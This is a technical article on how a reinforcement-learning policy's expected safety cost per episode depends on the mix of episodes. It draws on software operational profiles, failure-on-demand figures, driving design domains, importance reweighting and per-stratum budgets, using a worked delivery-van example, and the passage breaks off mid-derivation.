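# Operational profiles and the episode distribution behind an estimated per-episode safety cost

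## The average behind a per-episode safety cost

A per-episode safety cost measures how much unsafe behaviour an automated system produced in one run of its task. It is a standard tool in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. When some of the possible behaviour is dangerous, engineers add a second number for harm, the cost, and require its average over many runs to stay below a ceiling. That average depends on the mix of easy and hard runs. A warehouse robot that rarely meets people will usually have a lower average cost than an identical robot in a crowded aisle. Reliability engineers had already encountered this problem in telephone software and nuclear protection systems, and developers of self-driving cars face it now.

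### Cost, budget and starting state

The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as an ordinary Markov decision process plus a "constraint tuple". The ordinary process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward, an episode length, and a probability distribution over starting states. The constraint tuple consists of a cost function that assigns each step a value between 0 and 1, a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and a threshold.

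A policy is the rule that the trained system follows; for each state it assigns a probability to every action. One run of the policy from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the safety cost of the episode is the sum of the charges along the way. Without the discount, the constraint is

$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ the distribution of the starting state $s_0$, $c(s_t,a_t)$ the charge for the state and action at step $t$, $T$ the last step, and $d$ the cost budget, the highest expected cost per episode that the requirement allows. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, spell out what the expectation averages over: the starting state, the policy's own choices, and the way the surroundings respond.

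Training changes only the policy $\pi$, but the expected cost also depends on the starting distribution $\mu$, so a policy on its own has no expected cost. Wachi and colleagues include the starting distribution in the decision process, and their constraint tuple holds only the cost function, the discount and the threshold. This is sensible in a theory paper, where the process stays fixed throughout. It is riskier in a requirements document, where someone can easily write "expected cost per episode below 0.01" without specifying the process.

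A starting state can include the floor plan, the wheels' grip, the number of people nearby and the task, as well as a position. Drawing a starting state then means drawing a whole situation, and $\mu$ is the episode distribution, which gives the probabilities of different starting states, surroundings and tasks.

Many requirements concern a single event, such as a collision. If an episode's cost is 1 when the event happens at any point and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability that an episode contains a failure. Mestres and colleagues treat a limit on this probability as a separate constraint because it is not equivalent to a limit on summed cost. A robot that spends thirty steps inside a forbidden zone adds thirty to a sum of unsafe steps but only one to a count of failed episodes. The probability of entering an unsafe state is, however, never greater than the expected number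 of unsafe steps, an inequality given by Wachi and colleagues. A limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore also caps the failure probability at 0.01, provided that both refer to the same $\mu$.

A stricter version of the constraint would make $\mu$ irrelevant. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, requires the expected cost to stay within $d$ from every possible starting state. A policy that achieved this would meet the budget under any mix of starts, because an average of numbers that are all at most $d$ is itself at most $d$. But nobody can check every start in a continuous space, and the benchmark uses a weaker test. It runs the final policy for 128 episodes and calls it safe if the average cost is below 25. An average of 24 could mean that every start costs 24, or that a tenth of the starts cost 240 each and the rest cost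 nothing. In the second case, the average would be far above 25 in a building where most episodes begin from the costly starts.

### Operational profiles and failure on demand

Software reliability engineers call the mix of uses an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes it as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". John Musa, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used Fone Follower as his standard example, a telephone service adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers call in and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times. The service forwards their voice and fax calls to those numbers, and sends unanswered voice calls to a pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives the probability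 of each operation, and Briand (2010), in *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation*, gives the hourly counts used to calculate the probabilities.

| Operation | Occurrences per hour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 18,000 | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 17,000 | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 17,000 | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 15,000 | 0.15 |
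| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 12,000 | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 900 | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Delete a subscriber | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

Suppose the fax code fails once in every 1,000 fax calls and everything else works perfectly. With the profile in the table, the service fails on 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00015 of its operations, about 15 times an hour. Running the same program, a customer whose traffic is 60 per cent fax gets four times that failure rate per operation, and a customer who never sends or receives a fax gets no failures.

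For a more extreme case, suppose that recovery from a hardware failure (the bottom row) never works. In use, that would cause one failure per million operations. Musa describes projects with no reliability programme, which divide their test effort equally among all functions except the critical ones. A tester who ran all eleven operations equally often would record a failure in one test out of eleven, roughly 90,000 times the rate in the field. A rare failure may still be serious (a failed recovery might cut off every subscriber), so Musa allocates tests by how critical an operation is as well as how often it occurs.

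So a failure rate is incomplete without an operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, say that before measurement, engineers must define what counts as a failure, specify an operational profile, and set the target failure rate for those failures under that profile. They define the profile as the program's inputs and the relative frequency of each, which is more detailed than a list of operations. The added detail can matter because two offices with the same share of fax calls may send faxes of very different lengths, and a fault that only long faxes trigger will then appear mostly in the office that sends longer ones.

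To find the frequencies, Williams and Musa (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, have engineers list who or what can start an operation, list the operations, review the list with experts, find how often each operation occurs, and divide each count by the total. The counts come from system logs, earlier releases or business data, or from estimates where none of these exist. Williams and Musa estimate that this takes roughly half a staff hour per operation, for a list of twenty to several hundred operations. A profile is thus itself an estimate, and actual use can drift away from it.

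The same tutorial gives a small example of how a profile can guide repairs, and how those repairs can leave a product worse off if its use changes. A program spends 90 per cent of its time on operation A and 10 per cent on operation B. Each operation has ten faults, each fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team spends five hours on each operation, five faults remain in each, and the count weighted by use is 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted count is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If use then shifts so that B takes 90 per cent of the time, the weighted count is still 5 for the evenly repaired program but rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 for the one repaired to fit the old profile.

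The usual measure for equipment that acts only when called on is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a single demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was required to have a pfd of $10^{-3}$, or one failure in a thousand demands. In reinforcement learning terms, each demand is an episode, a failure has a cost of 1, the pfd is $J$, and the requirement is $d = 0.001$.

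*IEC 61508*, an international standard on functional safety, uses a similar term that can cause confusion here, the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). It mainly concerns hardware that may be out of service between tests and repairs. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes PFDavg from the pfd of a software component, which is a constant chance of failure at each demand, as with repeated throws of the same loaded die.

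Software failure is uncertain because we don't know when the environment will next produce an input on which the program fails. Littlewood explains that, in principle, a program that has failed on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. The pfd of a deterministic program is therefore the total probability, under the profile, of all the inputs on which it fails, and it stays constant only as long as the mix of demands does. Littlewood concludes that a product's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and remarks that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. He also wrote that reliability models at the time could not use test results from one environment to predict reliability in a different one.

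### The boundary of permitted conditions

Developers of automated driving systems describe operating conditions differently, using an operational design domain (ODD). This is the set of conditions that a system's designers intended it to handle, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Standards set out how to specify an ODD. An ODD shows whether a drive at night in light rain is within the intended conditions, but not how many such drives there are. Finding that out requires a profile, or what road-safety researchers call exposure, which is how often, or for what share of time or distance, a vehicle meets a given condition.

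Suppose two fleets use the same car and software, with an ODD that permits city streets by day and by night. In this invented example, the probability of a safety failure is 0.0001 for a day trip and 0.001 for a night trip. A commuter fleet that makes 90 per cent of its trips by day has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019 per trip. A fleet that mostly carries people home from bars and late shifts, and makes only 30 per cent of its trips by day, has an expected cost of 0.00073. If the budget is 0.0005, the commuter fleet meets it and the night fleet exceeds it, even though both stay within the ODD. Reweighting means replacing one fleet's weights in this average with the other's.

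An ODD can support a claim about cost if the claim covers the worst condition the ODD permits. Here that would mean a budget of 0.001, the night figure, which any fleet operating within the ODD could meet at any hour. That budget is more than five times the commuter fleet's actual cost, so a regulator who wanted one number for every fleet would have to accept a loose one.

### Training, evaluation and deployment

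A policy's training episodes, the episodes used to measure its safety cost, and the episodes it encounters in use can have three different distributions, though a paper may well use one symbol for all three.

A robot that learns on real hardware can do damage while it learns, so training can have its own safety requirement. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the expected cost to stay within $d$ at every training episode as well as for the finished policy, with a single starting distribution throughout. In offline learning, as described in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm receives a fixed collection of episodes recorded under some other policy and has to produce a new policy that meets the budget. The average cost in those episodes is the old policy's, and the new policy may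 enter states that the old one seldom visited.

Evaluation also involves choices, such as the difficulty level. Each family of tasks in the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues has three levels. In one family, a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and the higher levels have smaller goals and more hazards of more kinds. The budget of 25 is the same at all levels, so a policy judged safe at one level may not be safe at another.

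Mestres and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real machines without further training. They note that the average cost over independent episodes is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost for the starting distribution that produced those episodes. Running more episodes makes the estimate less noisy, but it doesn't account for differences between the simulator and the room where the drone will fly.

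One response is to train for the worst case. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) collect data in one nominal environment and require the policy to stay within its "safety budget" in every environment in a set around the nominal one. In their simulated control tasks, policies trained this way were considerably safer under disturbances than policies trained with standard safe reinforcement learning. The environments in the set differ in how they respond to actions but all have the same distribution of starting states, so the guarantee does not extend to a deployment where hard starts are more common.

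Testers sometimes make the mixes differ on purpose. Musa and Ackerman describe "testing compression", in which testers limit the repetition of similar cases to find faults sooner. In their example, the compression factor is 2, so they expect the failure rate in operation to be half the rate measured in test. Testers can easily correct for a mismatch if they know its size, but an unmeasured one could make the estimated failure rate too high or too low.

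Several kinds of evidence bear on how large the effect is in practice. The mathematical evidence includes *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), which recalculates a worst-case bound on the failure rate from the change in how often each segment of the code runs, and in some cases obtains a limit that holds for any change of profile. Experimenters have compared how often programs with known faults fail under different profiles. In reinforcement learning, researchers alter the episodes and measure the cost again. Simulation studies of driving oversample dangerous situations and correct for it afterwards. Other evidence comes from crash rates adjusted for where and when vehicles drive, and from the failure rates of language models on replayed user traffic.

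## How the expected cost changes with the mix of episodes

If only the mix of episodes changes, anyone who kept the test results for each stratum can calculate the new expected cost without running more tests. Suppose the makers of a self-driving delivery van run 10,000 test trips. Each trip is an episode, with a cost of 1 if the van does anything on a list of unsafe acts, from hitting something to drifting over a lane line, and 0 otherwise. The budget is $d = 0.005$, or five failed trips in a thousand. The failure rates in this example are far higher than a real operator would accept, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

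| Stratum | Failure rate | Test share | Deployment share | Weight | Test trips | Failures in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 9,000 | 9 |
| Night (dry) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.78 | 900 | 9 |
| Night rain | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 100 | 20 |

The weight is the deployment share divided by the test share.

### Averages over strata

Every trip belongs to exactly one stratum, so the expected cost is

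$$J(\pi,p)=\sum_i p_i\,c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of stratum $i$ and $c_i$ is the expected cost of an episode from that stratum. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, write the expected cost in the same way, treating every starting state as a stratum of its own. For the van, the test mix gives

$$0.90\times0.001+0.09\times0.01+0.01\times0.2=0.0038$$

and the deployment mix gives

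$$0.70\times0.001+0.25\times0.01+0.05\times0.2=0.0132.$$

The van passes its test comfortably and then exceeds the budget by a factor of 2.6, even though its software hasn't changed. The scale factor is about 3.5.

Most of the rise comes from the small increase in night rain trips. Deployment shifts 0.20 of the probability from day trips, 0.16 to night and 0.04 to night rain. The shift to night adds 0.16 × 0.009, or about 0.0014. The shift to night rain adds 0.04 × 0.199, or about 0.0080, which is 85 per cent of the total. The mix affects the average only because the strata have different failure rates.

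Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, apply the same formula to real roads in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. They wanted to know how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars drive. Their strata are map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. They multiply each cell's contribution to the human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven in that cell divided by the share of human miles driven there, the same weight as in the van's table.

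### Weights for single episodes

The correction also works one episode at a time. Let $p(\tau)$ and $q(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a whole episode $\tau$ in the test and in deployment, and $C(\tau)$ its cost. Then

$$J(\pi,q)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,C(\tau)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\,C(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[w(\tau)\,C(\tau)\big]$$

where $w(\tau)=q(\tau)/p(\tau)$ is the importance weight. The tester multiplies each recorded cost by its weight and takes the average. The van's 9, 9 and 20 failures then count as 7, 25 and 100, and 132 failures in 10,000 trips is again 0.0132. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, state the identity along with the condition it needs: anything that can happen in deployment must have some chance of happening in the test. Otherwise the weight has a zero in its denominator.

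Nobody knows the probability of a whole trip through a city, so the formula may look useless. But that probability is a product,

$$p(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu$ and $\pi$ are again the starting distribution and the policy, and $P$ is the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. If the policy and the dynamics are the same in deployment as in the test, their factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancel. What remains is

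$$w(\tau)=\frac{\mu'(s_0)}{\mu(s_0)}$$

with $\mu'$ the distribution of starts in deployment. The tester has to know how much more often a trip begins on a rainy night, but not how likely it was that a particular cyclist would swerve. Rain that begins halfway through a trip fits this scheme only if the starting state includes the weather to come.

The factors that remain in the weight depend on what changes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, covers the case where engineers want to evaluate a new policy using data from an old one. The probabilities of the starts and transitions cancel, so the weight is a product of action-probability ratios, one for each step. Katdare and colleagues consider a robot that moves from a simulator to the real world with the same policy and the same starts, so the weight is a product of transition-probability ratios.

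The weights of long episodes vary widely because each weight is a product of many ratios. In one experiment by Katdare and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid on which its moves go astray with probability 0.3 in the training environment and 0.1 in the target environment. A move that goes as intended has a ratio of 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and a stray move has a ratio of 0.1/0.3, about 0.33. A 20-move episode with no stray moves therefore has a weight of about 150, while one with six stray moves, the expected number in training, has a weight of about 0.05. The error bound that Katdare and colleagues derive grows exponentially with episode length, so they keep to about 100 steps.

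According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{D}$, up to a factor that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight under the target distribution. On the grid, $D$ grows by about 0.12 with each move, so $e^D$ is about 10 for 20 moves and more than 100,000 for 100 moves. For the van's change of mix, $D$ is only 0.16 however long the trips are, so $e^D$ is about 1.2. Correcting for a new mix of starts is therefore much easier than correcting for new dynamics.

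### Traffic and users that react

Other road users are part of the dynamics. The factors for their reactions cancel only if they would react the same way in the test and in deployment. For example, a driver who brakes for the van in both contributes the same factor to both probabilities.

Replayed traffic is an extreme case. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, uses the term "non-reactive log-replay agents" for simulated vehicles that repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes slightly earlier than the recorded driver did, the recorded car behind it carries on and hits it. A real driver would almost certainly slow down, but in the replay this has zero probability. Reweighting the data cannot recover the episodes that matter most, because the data do not contain them.

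The effect on measured cost can be large. *SimNet* (2021) tested the same driving planner in replayed traffic and in reactive traffic simulated by a learned model. The planner had 60 rear collisions with replay and 2 with reactive traffic, though some of the 60 were false alarms of the kind just described. Side collisions rose from 4 with replay to 9 with reactive traffic. The reactive simulation also showed that the planner sometimes waited for the car behind to move before setting off, a fault that replay had hidden. Replay can therefore overcount some types of failure and undercount others, so a tester can't treat it as a cautious estimate.

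In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 recorded scenes and gave the automated car a plausible path that differed from the recorded one. When they replayed the other vehicles unchanged, the car had at least one collision in 83 per cent of the scenes. They had selected scenes and paths for potential conflict, so the figure is not a collision rate for ordinary driving, but it does show that a replayed scene is of little use once the car leaves its recorded path in busy traffic.

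Reactive simulation removes only part of the problem. In nuPlan, reactive vehicles follow a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements because their behaviour is harder to model. People also adapt over longer periods than one episode. Drivers may learn that the van always yields and start cutting in front of it, which changes the dynamics. Customers who find the night service reliable may order more night deliveries, which would make the deployment mix depend on the policy. A chatbot user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, so the recorded second message depends on the model that refused. In all these cases the tester needs new episodes in which people, or realistic models of them, can respond to the current policy.

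### Precision after reweighting

The van's test average of 0.0038 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0038\times0.9962/10{,}000}$, or about 0.0006. The reweighted estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on only 100 trips in night rain. With $q_i$ for the deployment shares and $n_i$ for the number of test trips in each stratum, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2\,\frac{c_i(1-c_i)}{n_i}}\approx 0.0022.$$

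Night rain contributes 84 per cent of the estimate's variance. (If the tester averages the weighted costs directly and leaves the number of trips per stratum to chance, the standard error is slightly larger, about 0.0024.) The estimate of 0.0132 is still nearly four standard errors above the budget. Ten thousand trips in the deployment mix would have given a standard error of 0.0011.

The usual summary of lost precision is the effective sample size,

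$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}(w)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of episode $k$ and $n$ the number of episodes. The van's weights have a variance of 0.49, so 10,000 trips count as about 6,700. *Importance Sampling* (2015) links this quantity to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. For the van, the chi-squared divergence is the same 0.49.

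For rare failures, an effective sample size of 6,700 trips is too optimistic. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, return to the original definition, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an estimate from the same number of samples drawn from the target distribution. Unlike the formula above, that ratio depends on the quantity being averaged. For the van's failure rate, the original definition gives about 2,750 trips. The formula overstates the precision because the largest weights fall on the trips whose outcomes vary most.

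*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives the same warning but defends the formula as a general measure for averaging many different quantities from one sample. A safety tester usually cares about one quantity, and for that case Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity before applying the formula. When each episode's cost is 0 or 1, only failures count. The van's 38 failures are equivalent to about 30 equally weighted ones, which implies a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 18 per cent.

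A high effective sample size can also be a sign that a stratum is missing from the sample. Suppose night rain had made up only one test trip in 10,000, with dry nights making up the difference. A batch of 10,000 trips would then have a 37 per cent chance of containing no night rain. For such a batch, the formula would give an effective sample size of about 7,700, higher than in the original test, and the reweighted failure rate would be about 0.003, well inside the budget. The standard error would look fine too. *The sample size required in importance sampling* warns of this weakness in using the variance within a sample to judge whether the sample is large enough. A tester can catch the problem by first checking the number of trips in each stratum against the deployment shares.

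### Bounds on the change

Sometimes the tester has only the overall average, without the failure rate for each stratum. A bound is still possible if the weights are known. Since costs are never negative,

$$J(\pi,q)=\sum_i p_i\,w_i\,c_i\le w_{\max}\sum_i p_i\,c_i=w_{\max}\,J(\pi,p).$$

The largest weight is 5, so the deployment cost can be at most 5 × 0.0038 = 0.019. It would reach that figure if every failure in the test had happened in night rain. By the same inequality, an average cost of at most 0.001 in the test would keep the van within the budget of 0.005 under any mix in which no stratum is more than five times as common as in the test.

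Another bound uses the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one mix into the other. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, here (0.20 + 0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20. If costs lie between 0 and 1, moving that much probability can raise the average by at most 0.20, to 0.2038. If the tester also knows that every stratum has a failure rate between 0.001 and 0.2, the average can rise by at most 0.20 × 0.199, to 0.0436. Both limits are much looser than 0.019. If the tester knows only the 0-to-1 range, this bound can show that the cost is within budget only when less than 0.0012 of the probability moves.

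Total variation is more useful when deployment includes something the test did not. Suppose one trip in a hundred will be in fog, which was absent from the test, and the other trips keep their test proportions. The largest weight is then infinite, so its bound puts no limit on the expected cost. The total variation distance is only 0.01, so the expected cost is at most 0.0138, even if the van fails on every foggy trip.

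### Strata nobody sampled and differences within them

Reweighting can do little for a stratum with no data, such as fog in the example. The bound covers the worst case, but the failure rate in fog remains unknown until someone tests the van there or argues on engineering grounds that fog resembles a condition already tested. Chen and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem and left out the roughly 0.01 per cent of Waymo's miles that were in map cells with no matching data on human mileage. Leaving out such a small share of ordinary miles is reasonable, but leaving out the one per cent of trips in fog would be a poor choice because they might contain most of the failures.

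Reweighting also assumes that each stratum has the same internal make-up in the test and in deployment. Suppose the van fails on 5 per cent of trips in light night rain and 80 per cent in heavy night rain. If 80 of the 100 night-rain test trips had light rain and 20 had heavy rain, the average failure rate is 0.2, as in the table. Now suppose the van is deployed in a city where half the night rain is heavy. The failure rate in that stratum rises to 0.425, and the expected cost over all trips is about 0.024, above the supposed upper bound of 0.019. The bound used a weight of 5 for all night rain, but heavy night rain has gone from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent of trips, which requires a weight of 12.5.

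Finer strata reduce this error but leave fewer trips in each one. Twenty trips in heavy rain support only a rough estimate, though a tester who controls the conditions can run more. Chen and colleagues faced a similar choice about the size of their map cells. They note that smaller cells would in theory capture local differences better, but they chose larger ones because crash locations can be inaccurate and mileage data for minor roads are incomplete.

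### When the mix is unknown

Before launch, the van's makers may have only a rough idea of the deployment mix. They can turn the calculation round and find which mixes would meet the budget. Suppose they are confident about the proportion of day to night trips, 70 to 25, but not about the rain. Dry trips then have an average cost of 0.0032/0.95, or about 0.00337. If $r$ is the share of night rain, the requirement is

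$$0.00337\,(1-r)+0.2\,r\le0.005$$

which holds only while $r$ is below about 0.83 per cent, or one trip in 120. Even the 1 per cent of night rain in the original test would be too much with this proportion of night trips.

The threshold is uncertain because the failure rate in night rain is estimated from only 100 trips. The estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so the data are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.12 or as high as 0.28. The threshold would be about 1.4 per cent at the lower rate and about 0.6 per cent at the higher one, and a careful operator would use 0.6 per cent.

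With no information about the mix at all, the worst case is a deployment that consists entirely of the costliest stratum. For the van, that means an expected cost of 0.2, forty times the budget. Few operators know so little. If they can promise that at most 30 per cent of trips will be on dry nights and at most 0.5 per cent in night rain, the worst mix allowed has both shares at their limits. Its expected cost is

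$$0.695\times0.001+0.30\times0.01+0.005\times0.2\approx0.0047$$

which is just within the budget. Limits on shares are easier to defend than exact shares, and the operator can check them in use by counting trips.

### Taking night rain out of the ODD

The operator could instead exclude night rain from the operational design domain. The remaining trips keep their 70 to 25 ratio, and the expected cost per trip falls from 0.0132 to about 0.0034. It falls without any improvement to the driving because the excluded 5 per cent of trips cause three quarters of the failures.

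The lower figure assumes that the van recognises night rain and never drives in it. Suppose the operator checks the weather before each trip, cancels the trips it identifies as night rain, and runs the ones it misses. If it identifies 90 per cent of night-rain trips, the expected cost of the trips that go ahead is about 0.0044. The expected cost stays within budget as long as the operator identifies at least 84 per cent.

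Rain can also start during a trip, and then the van has to exit by stopping safely or handing over to somebody. Suppose the rain always begins after the trip has started and the van always detects it. The 5 per cent of trips with night rain still take place, and each now requires an exit. If the exit fails with probability $e$, the expected cost is 0.0032 + 0.05$e$, so $e$ has to stay below 0.036 to meet the van's budget. A van that stops in a live traffic lane whenever it rains might not achieve that. The testers also need to count these exits as episodes, because otherwise the record would omit failures that still happen on the road. If human drivers make the cancelled deliveries instead, their trips carry risks that the van's budget doesn't count.

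### How an optimised policy uses an average budget

So far the failure rates have been fixed. In training, the algorithm can choose them, within limits, by making the policy bolder or more careful in each stratum. Suppose it maximises expected reward under the test mix, $\sum_i p_i R_i$, while keeping $\sum_i p_i c_i$ within $d$. The standard method subtracts the cost from the reward at a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

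$$\sum_i p_i\,(R_i-\lambda\,c_i)+\lambda d.$$

The share $p_i$ multiplies both the reward and the cost of a stratum. An ideal optimiser that can choose separately in each stratum would therefore maximise $R_i-\lambda c_i$ in each, with the same $\lambda$ for common and rare strata. It wouldn't take more risk in a stratum just because that stratum is rare. The policy takes risks where caution would lose the most reward, for instance where driving safely means driving very slowly.

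The rarer a stratum is, the higher its failure rate can rise before the average exceeds the budget. With the other failure rates as in the table, the van could fail on 32 per cent of its trips in night rain and still meet the budget on the test mix. Its daytime failure rate could rise only from 0.001 to 0.0023. Hard driving conditions are often uncommon, so a policy's failures in a stratum that its developers rarely see can use up most of an average budget. Rarity in training adds to the problem, because an algorithm that encounters night rain once in a hundred episodes gets little practice in it.

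### Budgets for each stratum and for the worst case

Stricter requirements limit what the policy can do in night rain. The table below gives the highest failure rate that each requirement allows there, with the rates for day and dry night unchanged where possible. It also gives the speed at which the van could drive in night rain, as a percentage of its present speed, assuming for simplicity that the failure rate is proportional to the square of the speed.

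| The budget of 0.005 must hold for | Highest failure rate in night rain | Speed in night rain |
|---|---|---|
| The test mix | 0.32 | 126% |
| The deployment mix | 0.036 | 42% |
| Any mix with at most 30% night and 10% night rain | 0.014 | 26% |
| Any mix at all | 0.005 | 16% |

To meet a budget of 0.005 under any mix, every stratum must meet it separately, so the van would also have to halve its failure rate on dry nights. The operator could instead set a different budget for each stratum. Budgets of 0.001 for day, 0.01 for night and 0.036 for night rain average 0.005 under the deployment mix, and they give testers a figure to check in each stratum. Keeping to that average still requires a limit on the share of night rain. Strict budgets for rare strata also need more evidence. A hundred trips with a true failure rate of 0.005 would produce half a failure on average, too few to confirm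 the rate.

Worst-case constraints can apply to the dynamics as well as to the mix of episodes. Queeney and colleagues consider every transition model within a chosen distance of the nominal one, using measures such as total variation. They define this set separately for each state and action, so the constraint covers the worst allowed transitions at every step. A larger distance protects against more unexpected dynamics but leaves the policy fewer ways to earn reward.

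Some per-stratum budgets are impossible to meet. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent a collision if the episode begins with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Their method exempts starts that no policy can make safe and applies the budget to each of the others. A neural network learns a separate penalty weight $\lambda(s)$ for every starting state. The weight keeps rising where no policy can meet the budget, which identifies the impossible starts. Those starts still have costs, so a deployment with more of them would have a higher average cost.

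Ma and colleagues tested the per-start method on simulated robots that had to collect rewards while avoiding obstacles, with unsafe actions in at most 10 per cent of steps. In one task, a standard method with an average constraint met the limit on average, at 9.8 per cent, but exceeded it in 47 of 100 test episodes. The per-start method exceeded it in 8, and its reward was 7.5 compared with 11.0. In another task, the per-start method exceeded the limit in 3 of 100 episodes, compared with 52 for the safest standard method, and its reward was 17.1 compared with 18.8. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of per-start budgets, because the per-start method was also more cautious overall, averaging about 6 per cent unsafe steps in both tasks. An episode can also exceed the limit through bad luck after a safe start.

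In three other tasks, where simulated robots had to walk below a speed limit, the per-start method earned more reward than the standard ones. The extra reward probably came from differences in the training algorithms, although Ma and colleagues offer a theorem that, under strong assumptions, per-start constraints lead to at least as much reward as an average constraint. A policy that meets the budget from every start also meets it on average, so when every start can be made safe, the best policy under the average constraint must earn at least as much reward as the best one under per-start constraints.

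Developers of language models face the same choice, with prompts as the starting states. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes a method for training models to be helpful and harmless, first aims for a safe response to every prompt, then relaxes this aim to a limit on the expected cost over a distribution of prompts. The developers chose that distribution and changed it during training. Once the model handled most of the safety-related prompts well, they added new ones from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

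Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for the way safe responses can offset unsafe ones in an average. In this kind of training, a very safe response can have a negative cost. Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues therefore count negative costs as zero and penalise the resulting average, which is zero only if every response is safe. Costs of 0 and 1 don't allow this kind of offset, but the average can still be low when one stratum is dangerous, if enough episodes come from safe strata.

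Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small models. With Safe RLHF, the Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters had an average cost of −6.9, well within the limit, but 23 per cent of its responses were unsafe. With the new method, 9 per cent were unsafe, and the model also scored higher for helpfulness. A third method made the model more helpful than either but left 46 per cent of its responses unsafe. These scores came from the same kind of scoring models used in training. When GPT-4 was the judge, on a largely different set of prompts, it rated 31 per cent of the new method's responses unsafe, compared with 54 per cent for Safe RLHF. The new method was still safer, but its measured rate of unsafe responses more than tripled when the judge and the mix of prompts changed.

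## Confidence bounds when tests do not match use

The delivery van's makers could reweight the 38 failures they recorded in testing, but the most critical systems usually have no failures to reweight. If a nuclear protection system fails during reliability testing, engineers correct the software and start again from the first test, so the final record contains only successes. The estimated failure rate is then zero in every stratum and under any weighting of the strata. Its calculated standard error is also zero, whether there were ten tests or ten thousand. A safety claim therefore has to rest on a confidence bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results.

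### The bound when the profiles match

A system whose probability of failure on demand (pfd) is $b$ passes $N$ independent tests with probability $(1-b)^N$. If $b$ is large, this probability is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against a large $b$. The tester chooses a small probability $\alpha$, often 0.05 or 0.01, and finds the pfd at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

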